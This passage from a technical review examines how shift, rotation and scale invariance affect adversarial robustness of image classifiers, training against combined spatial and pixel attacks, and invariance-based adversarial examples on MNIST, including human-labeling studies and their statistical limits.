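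In one set, each class contained $n$ random signals at right angles to each other. The shifted copies of even one such signal together span all 2,000 dimensions, so an invariant network has to handle classes that are far more varied than the training signals. In the other set, the signals were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no new dimensions.

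The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example, so larger numbers mean greater robustness.

| Signals and network | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

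Invariance cut the distance by more than half on the random signals but at least roughly doubled it on the waves. Every wave has a mean of zero, so by the theorem no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the two classes of waves. The convolutional network separated them with a nonlinear boundary, so the theorem can't predict how robust a real convolutional network will be on a given dataset.

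Singla and colleagues used a third set of signals to test whether the number of dimensions or the margin matters more. They added to each signal a component shared by its class, which guarantees a minimum margin, and trained only fully connected networks. Without the shared component, the distance to an adversarial example fell from 0.106 to 0.060 as $n$ rose from 50 to 200. With a strong shared component, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170, so adding dimensions did little harm while the margin stayed wide.

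A tentative explanation is that invariance lowers robustness when the shifted copies of the training images bring the classes closer together. This explanation fits the results for the dots and the synthetic signals, but nobody knows how often this happens with photographs.

### Equivariant layers that appear to raise robustness

Evidence suggests that invariance to rotations can also reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam in which training on rotated pictures made networks more invariant to rotation but less robust to adversarial perturbations. This happened in both ordinary convolutional networks and networks with rotation-equivariant layers.

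Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with parallel branches and combined their features. One branch was an ordinary convolution, one was equivariant to 90-degree rotations, and in some versions a third processed the image at several scales. On CIFAR-100, with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, the ordinary network kept 2.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.7% with the rotation branch, 21.3% with the scale branch and 29.6% with both.

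They also built a ten-layer network in which every convolution was equivariant to quarter turns and compared it with an ordinary network trained with PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack, in percent.

| Network | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 67.0 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 42.1 |
| Equivariant, standard training | 65.0 | 58.9 | 52.4 | 37.8 |

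If correct, the result would be remarkable, because a network trained without adversarial examples almost matches one trained on them. A budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255, at which standard CIFAR-10 networks normally classify almost no images correctly.

There are two reasons to doubt it. Wang and colleagues report results only for FGSM and PGD, not for AutoAttack or an attack adapted to their design. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensembles also combined several resolutions and needed no adversarial training. They passed a stronger test than this, but an adapted attack later reduced their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%.

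The gains also depend heavily on how the layers are arranged. With ten layers, two other designs with equivariant convolutions had almost no accuracy left under PGD at the larger budgets. One applied the layers in sequence, and the other combined the branches with learned weights. If equivariance itself protected the network, these designs should have benefited too. The parallel design may also give the network extra features, so a fair comparison would need an ordinary network of the same size.

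Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions, are also hard to reconcile with a general benefit. At a budget of 0.01, average accuracy on the attacked pictures was 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% with the rotation branch. It was 3.0% with both the rotation and scale branches, although that combination had been the most robust on uncorrupted pictures.

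Their theory does not explain a gain either. It shows that the gradient of an equivariant network has the same length at a picture and at its rotated copies. This makes the copies about equally easy to attack, but doesn't make any of them hard to attack. Another theorem covers small movements of a picture along the path traced by rotation. Quarter turns produce only four separate pictures, so there is no such path, and PGD can change the pixels in any direction anyway.

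An earlier paper, *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018), found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is easier to believe because the layers are designed to handle the same kind of change that the attacks make.

### Whether the results conflict

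The two main studies use different transformations, networks and comparisons.

| | Singla and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | All circular shifts | Quarter turns and a few scales |
| Property studied | Invariance of the output, measured by consistency | Equivariance of some or all layers |
| Comparison | Networks less invariant to shifts | An ordinary convolutional network |
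| Attack | PGD, mostly with ten steps | FGSM and PGD |

Robustness depends heavily on how many transformations the classifier is invariant to. A linear classifier that is invariant to quarter turns can use any pattern that a quarter turn leaves unchanged. In a 28 by 28 image, quarter turns exchange the pixels in groups of four, so the classifier can use 196 group averages instead of one overall mean. The averaging argument now uses the four rotated copies of the white dot, whose average is four dots of brightness 1/4. The distance to the boundary is the length of this average, $\sqrt{4 \times 1/16} = 1/2$, compared with 1/28 for circular shifts.

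Invariance to quarter turns should therefore reduce robustness much less than invariance to all shifts, and Wang and colleagues' comparison network was already equivariant to translation, as any convolutional network is. Their results and those of Singla and colleagues can both be correct. Wang and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Kamath and colleagues, because both studies used rotation-equivariant layers, but Kamath and colleagues varied the amount of rotation in the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the layers.

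Neither study supports a general rule. Shift invariance provably lowers robustness to pixel perturbations in some cases, but it raised robustness in the experiment with waves. The claim that rotation and scale layers raise robustness still needs to be tested with stronger attacks.

### Pixel attacks on pictures that have moved

Training against pixel perturbations does not reliably protect a network from rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues used their grid search over rotations and translations to test networks trained on L-infinity perturbations. On MNIST, the pixel-trained network had a grid accuracy of 1%, compared with 26% for the standard network. The drop came mostly from translation, since accuracy under the worst translation alone fell from 90% to 34%, while accuracy under the worst rotation alone stayed at about 71%. On CIFAR-10, pixel training raised grid accuracy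 from 3% to 6%. It slightly lowered accuracy under rotations or translations alone, partly because accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 93% to 80%.

Engstrom and colleagues also combined PGD with rotations and translations, and found that the losses in accuracy approximately added up. For example, if a pixel attack alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 points and a spatial attack alone lowered it by 30, the combined attack would lower it by about 50.

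A simple statistical model explains why a classifier may have to choose between the two kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh used it to study spatial attacks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), and Rowe and colleagues extended their analysis. Each image has a label $y$ of 1 or −1. One pixel in a known position usually equals $y$. Every other pixel is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta y$, which biases it slightly towards the label. With 784 pixels and $\eta = 3/28$, or about 0.11, one of these noisy pixels barely helps predict the label, but their sum has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time.

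A pixel adversary with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift the mean of every weak pixel from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so their sum tends to indicate the wrong label. The strong pixel keeps its sign, because a change of $2\eta$, about 0.21, is too small to reverse it. A spatial adversary swaps the strong pixel with one of the weak ones. This hardly affects a classifier that adds up all the pixels, but it defeats one that uses only the strong pixel's usual position. The best classifier against the pixel adversary therefore relies on the strong pixel, while the best one against the spatial adversary relies on the weak ones.

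Tramèr and Boneh showed that, in this model, an adversary who mixes the two attacks is stronger than one who must choose one. Their adversary used a weighted mixture, whereas Rowe and colleagues allowed both attacks at full strength and proved that no linear classifier can then be right more than half the time if the strong pixel can move to an eighth of all positions, which is 98 positions in the example. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so deep networks may do better.

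### Training on both kinds of attack

Rowe and colleagues tested how much robustness training can recover in real networks. Like Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, they penalise disagreement between the network's outputs for the original picture and an attacked version, here with a weight $\beta$. They tried several ways of producing the attacked version:

- Pixel training uses PGD, and spatial training uses the worst of ten random rotations and translations.
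- Union training computes both and keeps the one that changes the output more.
- Composition training takes the worst of the ten moved pictures and then applies PGD to it.
- Mixed training chooses at random between a pixel attack, a spatial attack and a composition for each picture.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with $\beta = 6$, as percentages of test images labelled correctly. The spatial attack is a grid of 300 rotations and translations, and the pixel attack is an adaptive version of AutoAttack. In the last column, the adversary applies both to the same image.

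| Training | Unaltered | Spatial attack | Pixel attack | Either attack | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel | 84.9 | 18.5 | 53.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Spatial | 94.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Union | 84.7 | 77.4 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Composition | 82.8 | 68.0 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Mixed | 83.7 | 76.0 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

Union training lowered pixel robustness by only 2.3 points compared with pixel training, and spatial robustness by 4.6 points compared with spatial training. A network can therefore keep most of both kinds of robustness, as long as the adversary has to choose one attack. Most of the loss in accuracy on unaltered pictures comes from the pixel attack, since spatial training raised that accuracy.

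Pictures that the adversary both moves and perturbs are much harder to classify. The union-trained network lost 7 points to the spatial attack and 34 to the pixel attack. If these losses added up, accuracy under the combined attack would be about 43%, but it was 14%. Many pictures that withstood each attack alone failed under the combination, so Engstrom and colleagues' additive rule does not hold for this network. The rule comes closer for the network with mixed training, where it predicts 42% and accuracy was 35%.

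Mixed training also did much better against the combined attack than training only on combined examples. Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternating between attacks keeps the network from specialising too much. The advantage was less consistent on MNIST, where mixed training did better with $\beta = 6$ (62% compared with 58%) but worse with $\beta = 1$ (49% compared with 56%).

All the figures for combined attacks are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The attack first finds the rotation and translation that do the most harm alone, then perturbs the pixels of the resulting image. Another rotation and translation might do less harm alone but leave the network more vulnerable to the pixel attack. Running PGD at every grid point would be a stronger test, but it would take about 300 times as many runs.

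### Balancing several attacks

The trade-off also depends on the type of spatial attack. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Ke Sun, Mingjie Li and Zhouchen Lin trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps and tested them on rotations, translations and smooth warps. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (a set of larger photographs), robustness to rotation and translation tended to fall as PGD training became stronger, which agrees with earlier work by Kamath and colleagues. Robustness to warps rose steadily, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that training against pixel perturbations partly protects against warps.

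To explain the difference, Sun and colleagues computed which pixels most affect each network's output. Networks trained on pixel attacks or warps depended mainly on the outlines of objects, while those trained on rotations and translations depended on pixels spread across the picture. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the trade-off is fundamental. The result is suggestive, but it does not rule out a network with both kinds of robustness, and Rowe and colleagues' union training came fairly close to producing one.

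Joint training on several attacks can minimise either the mean of their losses, called average training, or only the largest loss, called max training. When one attack is much stronger than the rest, its loss is almost always the largest, so max training becomes little more than training on that attack.

Sun and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. Let $L_0$ be the loss on unaltered pictures and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ the losses under the pixel, warp and rotation-translation attacks. At each step, their method chooses weights $\alpha_i$ that make the weighted losses as equal as possible:

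$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_i L_i - \alpha_j L_j)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i = 1,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} \alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i] = r,\;\; \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

A larger $r$ gives the attacks more weight relative to unaltered pictures. The aim is a Pareto-optimal network, meaning one where no loss can be reduced without increasing another. Training networks with different values of $r$ approximates the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises.

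The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, averaged over several strengths of each attack. The last column also includes changes of scale.

| Training | Pixel attack | Warps | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| PGD | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Spatial (warps and rotations) | 12.1 | 83.6 | 41.0 |
| Max | 52.0 | 85.3 | 40.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
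| Pareto | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

PGD training against pixel perturbations reduced accuracy under rotation and translation from 57% to 19%. However, the spatial attack follows gradients, which worked poorly for rotations in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Their grid search reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%, so the 57% figure probably overstates robustness, although the two attacks also allowed different ranges of movement.

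Pareto training beat simple averaging by only about one point per attack. The gain was larger when Sun and colleagues doubled the usual pixel budget to 16/255 during training. Averaging then reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 56%, while Pareto training with $r = 3.7$ kept it at 80%. Pareto training also raised accuracy under rotation and translation from 51% to 68%, but lowered robustness to pixel attacks by about five points. Adjusting the weights is therefore most useful when one attack would otherwise dominate the training.

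Pareto training uses each attack separately and never includes pictures that the adversary has both moved and perturbed. Rowe and colleagues' union-trained network wasn't trained on such pictures either, and its accuracy on them was only 14%, so Pareto training would probably also need combined examples to withstand them.

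## Classifiers that ignore changes people see

If the content of a picture changes and a classifier keeps its old label, the classifier is wrong, but robust accuracy counts its answer as correct. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this failure in two papers in 2018 and 2019. Tramèr and colleagues then showed that training a digit classifier to withstand large pixel perturbations can make the failure more common.

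### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an invertible network. Such a network has as many outputs as inputs, and running it backwards recovers the image from the outputs. In their ImageNet network, 1,000 of the outputs are the class scores, $z_s$, and the classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to that of the ordinary network VGG-19 (28.7%) but higher than that of ResNet-50 (24.7%).

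The attack takes the scores of one picture, $x_A$, and the unused outputs of another, $x_B$, and runs the network backwards on the combination:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_A),\, z_n(x_B)\big).$$

The classifier gives $x'$ exactly the same 1,000 scores as $x_A$, but to a person $x'$ looks like $x_B$. The same attack worked on MNIST. A gradient search found pictures like this for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards, although the scores matched only approximately. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues later found such pictures for adversarially trained networks too.

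Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for scores that predict the label but does not require those scores to reflect everything in the picture that bears on the label. The network can base its scores on one reliable cue and leave the other cues in the unused outputs. A second classifier they trained on the unused outputs alone performed better than the original.

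Their remedy sets the two classifiers against each other. The second classifier, with parameters $\phi$, learns to predict the label from the unused outputs, while the main network learns to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(z_s, y) - L_\phi(z_n, y)\big].$$

After this training, swapping the unused outputs of two digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit. Another test used MNIST images with an extra pixel whose position gives away the class. When that pixel was removed from the test images, the invertible network's error rate was 57% with ordinary training and 35% with the new loss. Both networks had made almost no errors on the training images, so the new loss reduced but did not eliminate the reliance on that pixel.

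These attacks put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that invariance-based adversarial examples are trivial to find without a limit if only the final label matters. For a picture of an 8, any ordinary picture of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count.

### Excessive invariance within a norm budget

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the same failure within a norm budget. They show how a defence can cause it, using a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. This classifier is very robust in the L-infinity norm, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a change of less than 0.5 rarely affects the rounded image. But rounding also erases a stroke with a brightness of 0.45 on a black background, which a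 person can plainly see. In their illustration, a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

Another example shows that testing only for sensitivity can miss half of a classifier's errors. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier computes the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It still labels nearly all random points correctly, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

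An adversary can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ten missing coordinates until its length is 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier computes the same length as before and still labels it "inner". The adversary can also start from a point on the outer sphere and increase the missing coordinates, shrinking the others to keep the point on that sphere, until the classifier's label changes to "inner". A test for sensitivity therefore finds errors only around points on the outer sphere, and a test for excessive invariance finds them only around points on the inner sphere.

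In the formal definitions of Tramèr and colleagues, both kinds of adversarial example lie within a budget $\varepsilon$ of an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. An invariance-based example $x^*$ must also gain a real new label, not just fall into the oracle's garbage class, $\bot$:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The definition of a sensitivity-based example requires only that the classifier's label changes. It omits the oracle on the assumption that every image within the budget keeps its true label. If that assumption is correct, no invariance-based example exists within the budget.

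### Why no single budget is right

Whether the assumption can hold depends on how well the distance fits the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Formally, whenever $O(x) = O(x_1)$ and $O(x) \neq O(x_2)$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

Pixel norms do not match human judgments of similarity. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the line one column to the right changes 40 pixels but leaves it a 1, while adding a bar of six white pixels at the top turns it into a 7. The 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is, in both L0 distance (6 versus 40) and L2 distance (about 2.4 versus 6.3).

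With an L0 budget of five pixels, robustness does not cover the shifted 1, so the classifier may get it wrong. A budget of 40 pixels covers the shifted 1, but a classifier that is robust at that budget must also label the 7 as a 1. With a budget from six to 39 pixels, a robust classifier must label the 7 as a 1 and may still get the shifted 1 wrong.

The general argument is the same. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives $x$ a different true label:

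$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\}.$$

If the norm is misaligned around $x$, some image with the same true label is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$ away from $x$. A budget smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ does not cover that image, while a budget of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or more includes an image with a different true label, which a robust classifier misclassifies.

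A single norm budget cannot prevent both errors, but this argument does not prove that every classifier must make one of them, since the oracle makes neither. A classifier could be robust to changes of five pixels and also handle shifts because of its design or training data.

### An aligned distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance to replace the norm, which might solve the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

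Given an aligned distance for digits, a classifier needs only one correctly labelled example of each digit. It gives a new image the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that an image of a 4 is closer to the example of a 4 than to the other nine, and the same holds for every digit, so the classifier is always correct.

Conversely, a perfect classifier $f$ makes it easy to define a distance that is aligned with the oracle. The distance between two images is 0 if $f$ gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. However, this distance cannot measure how much an image has changed within its class.

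The proof covers distances that are right for every image. A distance that is right for most images may still be useful, but it will tend to fail where a classifier of similar quality would. Distances computed with neural networks also have this problem.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the norm with a measure that depends on the direction of the change. They call a direction $u$ unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. If $U(x)$ is the set of unsafe directions and $g(x, u)$ is the distance to the label change along $u$, the threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

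$$d(x, \delta) = \sup_{u \in U(x)} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{g(x, u)}.$$

A perturbation that changes the true label has a threat of at least 1, so a limit below 1 excludes all such perturbations. Noise or blur can have a large norm and still have a low threat if it points away from the other classes. But computing $U(x)$ and $g(x, u)$ exactly requires the oracle, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. With this estimate, a limit below 1 no longer guarantees that the true label stays the same.

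### Turning one digit into another

To find invariance-based examples, Tramèr and colleagues look for a small change that makes a digit resemble a different digit. Their attack doesn't use a classifier, because they wanted to test many networks on the same images and collecting human labels is expensive.

Suppose the original image is an 8. The attack takes the training images of all other digits, except the least typical 20%. It rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These changes should not affect which digit a person sees. The attack then chooses the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3.

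Copying every difference would change more pixels than necessary, so the attack uses a clustering algorithm to group the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into connected-looking regions. The 8-to-3 example has three regions, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations to try. Only one matters, the part of the 8 that a 3 does not have. To choose a combination without asking a person, the attack uses a generative network trained on digits to score how plausible each candidate is as the new digit. This refinement halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels.

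The L-infinity version is simpler. It only searches pairs of digits that are easy to confuse, such as a 1 and a 7, and then moves every pixel towards its value in the target image by at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the result is a blend of the two digits, in which new strokes on the black background have a brightness of 0.4 and old white strokes that should disappear still have a brightness of 0.6.

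Tramèr and colleagues also made 50 images by hand. One of the researchers used an image editor that enforces the budget and changed random test digits until they seemed to show something else.

### What 40 people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered images. They all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the automated images and 26% of the hand-made ones. With a budget of 0.4, it changed for 37% and 88%. The automated L0 attack changed the label for 55% of images.

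The hand-made images probably improved so much between 0.3 and 0.4 because new strokes could get closer in brightness to old ones. At 0.3, a new stroke can reach a brightness of only 0.3, while an old white one keeps at least 0.7. At 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6. With a budget of 0.5, an adversary could turn any black and white digit into uniform grey, so 0.4 is already close to enough to erase the original completely.

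These percentages are less precise than they look. The 40 people gave about 2,000 labels to at least 350 altered images, an average of fewer than six labels per image.

It is also unclear how labels were counted as changed for the automated images. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the judges had to agree on a new label. For the L0 attack, however, they report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107, although there were only 100 images. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues on an earlier version of the study gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. For the L-infinity attack at 0.3, it reports 14 changed labels under the 70% rule and 21 when the most common answer decides. The published 55% and 21% therefore seem to be based on the most common answer, and the 37% at a budget of 0.4 may be too. The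 88% for hand-made images explicitly uses the 70% rule.

### A correct certificate for the wrong label

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues published a network with a certificate for this budget. The certificate proves that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4 can change the label the network assigns. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their altered images.

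On the 100 automated images, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate. It matched the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

A program that always returned the original label would get the same results. It would be right on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones, because those are the shares for which people kept the original label. The network behaved almost exactly like this program, which is what its training was meant to achieve.

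The samples are small, with 100 automated images and 50 hand-made ones. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 53% to 72% for the automated images and from about 6% to 24% for the hand-made ones, but even the upper ends are well below 87%. The hand-made images were designed to change the label, so 12% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better editor could only lower it. It is not an estimate of accuracy on typical perturbed digits.

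The proof itself is mathematically correct. The false assumption is that the label should stay the same throughout a ball of radius 0.4.

### Robust and undefended networks compared

Tramèr and colleagues then compared six networks on the altered images that people gave a new label. There were 55 such images for the L0 attack, 21 for the L-infinity attack at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The table also shows each network's ordinary robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. ABS classifies an image by comparing it with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS rounds the pixels first. The sparse network is a defence against L0 perturbations. All figures are percentages.

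| Network | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agrees with people, L0 | Agrees with people, L-infinity 0.3 | Agrees with people, L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| PGD training, L-infinity | 92 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| ABS | 8 | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| PGD training, L2 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Sparse | 8 | 38 | 19 | 27 |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every test, and the two networks with the highest L-infinity robustness failed on all 21 images at a budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS has a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled images at that budget. (Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 for most networks, presumably because a larger change is easier to detect.)

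With so few images, small differences in the table mean little. The undefended network's 33% at a budget of 0.3 is seven images out of 21. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images, slightly less often than ABS and the network trained on L-infinity perturbations. It agreed with people on none of the L-infinity images, no better than the robust networks.

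Another experiment gives better evidence than the table because it used one network design and varied only the adversarial training budget, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered images. A similar series with L1 training, which Tramèr and colleagues used as a substitute for L0 training, gave the same result.

The excessive invariance also extended beyond the training budget, but the robustness did not. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3, and it agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on images altered by 0.3 or more. A small training budget therefore doesn't necessarily prevent excessive invariance.

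All these experiments use MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off for photographs once networks become that robust, but they did not test this in their experiments with people.

### Features that are too robust

A network can be this invariant and still label nearly all ordinary test digits correctly, apparently because MNIST doesn't contain pairs like the original 3 and the altered version that people read as a 5. If the training set contained such pairs, a network with a large budget could not fit both labels. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the altered images would be unlikely to appear even in a much larger dataset collected in the same way.

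This explains how an overly robust network can fit the training data. To do well on new test data, the network must also rely on a feature that predicts the label there and survives large perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. It has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it predicts that class fairly well in MNIST, and L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.4 hardly change it.

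They study the idea with an artificial dataset. Each example has a hidden class $z$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d + 2$ features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \frac{1 + 1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\Big).$$

The oracle uses only the sign of $x_1$. In the real world, $k$ is high, so the other features are almost useless. With $k = 100$, for instance, $x_2$ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which makes accidental patterns more reliable. The model represents this by lowering $k$ to just above 1 in the dataset, and with $k = 1.02$, $x_2$ matches the class 99% of the time.

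A classifier that returns the sign of $x_2$ then has an accuracy of about 99%. No L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer, since $x_2$ is always 1 or −1, so its nominal robust accuracy is also about 99%. But $x_1$ is only 0.5 or −0.5, so a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 reverses the true label. An adversary with a budget of 0.99 can therefore change the true label of every example without changing $x_2$, and can make the classifier disagree with the oracle every time.

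The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy on this dataset is instead too sensitive to small changes. Because a small share of the labels are wrong, $x_1$ does not predict the recorded label perfectly, so the most accurate classifier also uses the many weak features $x_3, \dots, x_{d+2}$. As in Tramèr and Boneh's model, small changes to these features are enough to change the output, here with a budget proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. Training on this dataset can therefore produce a classifier that is too sensitive if the goal is accuracy, or too invariant if the goal is robustness at a large budget.

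### Adding shifts and rotations in training

In this model, developers who know that the label doesn't depend on $x_2, \dots, x_{d+2}$ can fix the problem by randomising those features during training, so that only $x_1$ remains useful. For digits, they know that small rotations and shifts don't change the label.

Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an adversary that first rotates and translates the digit, within the limits that Engstrom and colleagues used, and then adds an L-infinity perturbation. At each training step they drew ten random movements, ran 40 steps of PGD on each and kept the strongest result. For testing, they ran 100 steps of PGD at every rotation and translation on the grid. This is a more thorough version of the combined attack that Rowe and colleagues used.

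Robust accuracy fell as the budget grew, much as the model predicts. The training set now contains each digit in many positions, and some of these versions lie close to digits of other classes. The attack that creates invariance-based examples relies on this closeness, since it moves a training image of another digit until it nearly matches the original. A network that must label every moved digit correctly can no longer keep one label throughout a large ball around each of them. Part of the loss in robust accuracy is therefore desirable, because at large budgets the network can reach a perfect score only by mislabeling some images.

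The networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often on the images altered by up to 0.4, but those trained with large pixel budgets still did worse than the undefended network. Rotations and shifts make some overly robust features less useful, but not all. Rotating an 8, for example, hardly changes how many bright pixels it has.

### Training on both kinds of example

A more direct approach is to include invariance-based examples in the training data with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They found that the labels from the automated attack were unreliable, so they had ten people label 500 of the automated images and used the most common answer for each as its training label.

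This criticism does not affect the figures of Tramèr and colleagues, who used human labels throughout. It fits their results, since the automated attack at a budget of 0.4 left the human label unchanged for about two in three images. But it means that the attack cannot produce training data in bulk unless people check the labels.

The table gives each network's accuracy in percent. "PGD" means training or testing on PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.3. The last column gives accuracy on the hand-made images of Tramèr and colleagues, measured against human labels.

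| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD attack | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Standard, then automated images with the attack's labels | 7.9 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| Standard, then automated images with human labels | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| PGD | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| PGD, then automated images with human labels | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once, with human labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

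PGD training lowered accuracy on the hand-made images from 80% to 58%, which confirms the trade-off on a different network. Training on the two kinds of example in sequence recovered some of that accuracy but lost much of the robustness to PGD. Training on both at once worked better, though the jointly trained network was still less accurate under PGD than the PGD-trained one and less accurate on hand-made images than the standard one. If an adversary used both kinds of example, the jointly trained network would have the highest overall accuracy when between 43% and 90% of them were invariance-based.

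The evidence is limited because Rauter and colleagues used one small network, 500 training examples from a single attack and about 100 test images of each kind. Accuracy also fluctuated widely during training. At one point the jointly trained network reached 87% accuracy under PGD and 76% on the hand-made images, but using test results to choose the best point in training would overstate the method's performance.

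### Large perturbations that leave nothing to recognise

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies perturbations so large that people can no longer read the image, although the classifier still returns the original label. The usual limit is reversed, so that the change must have at least a given size:

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \geq \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') = y.$$

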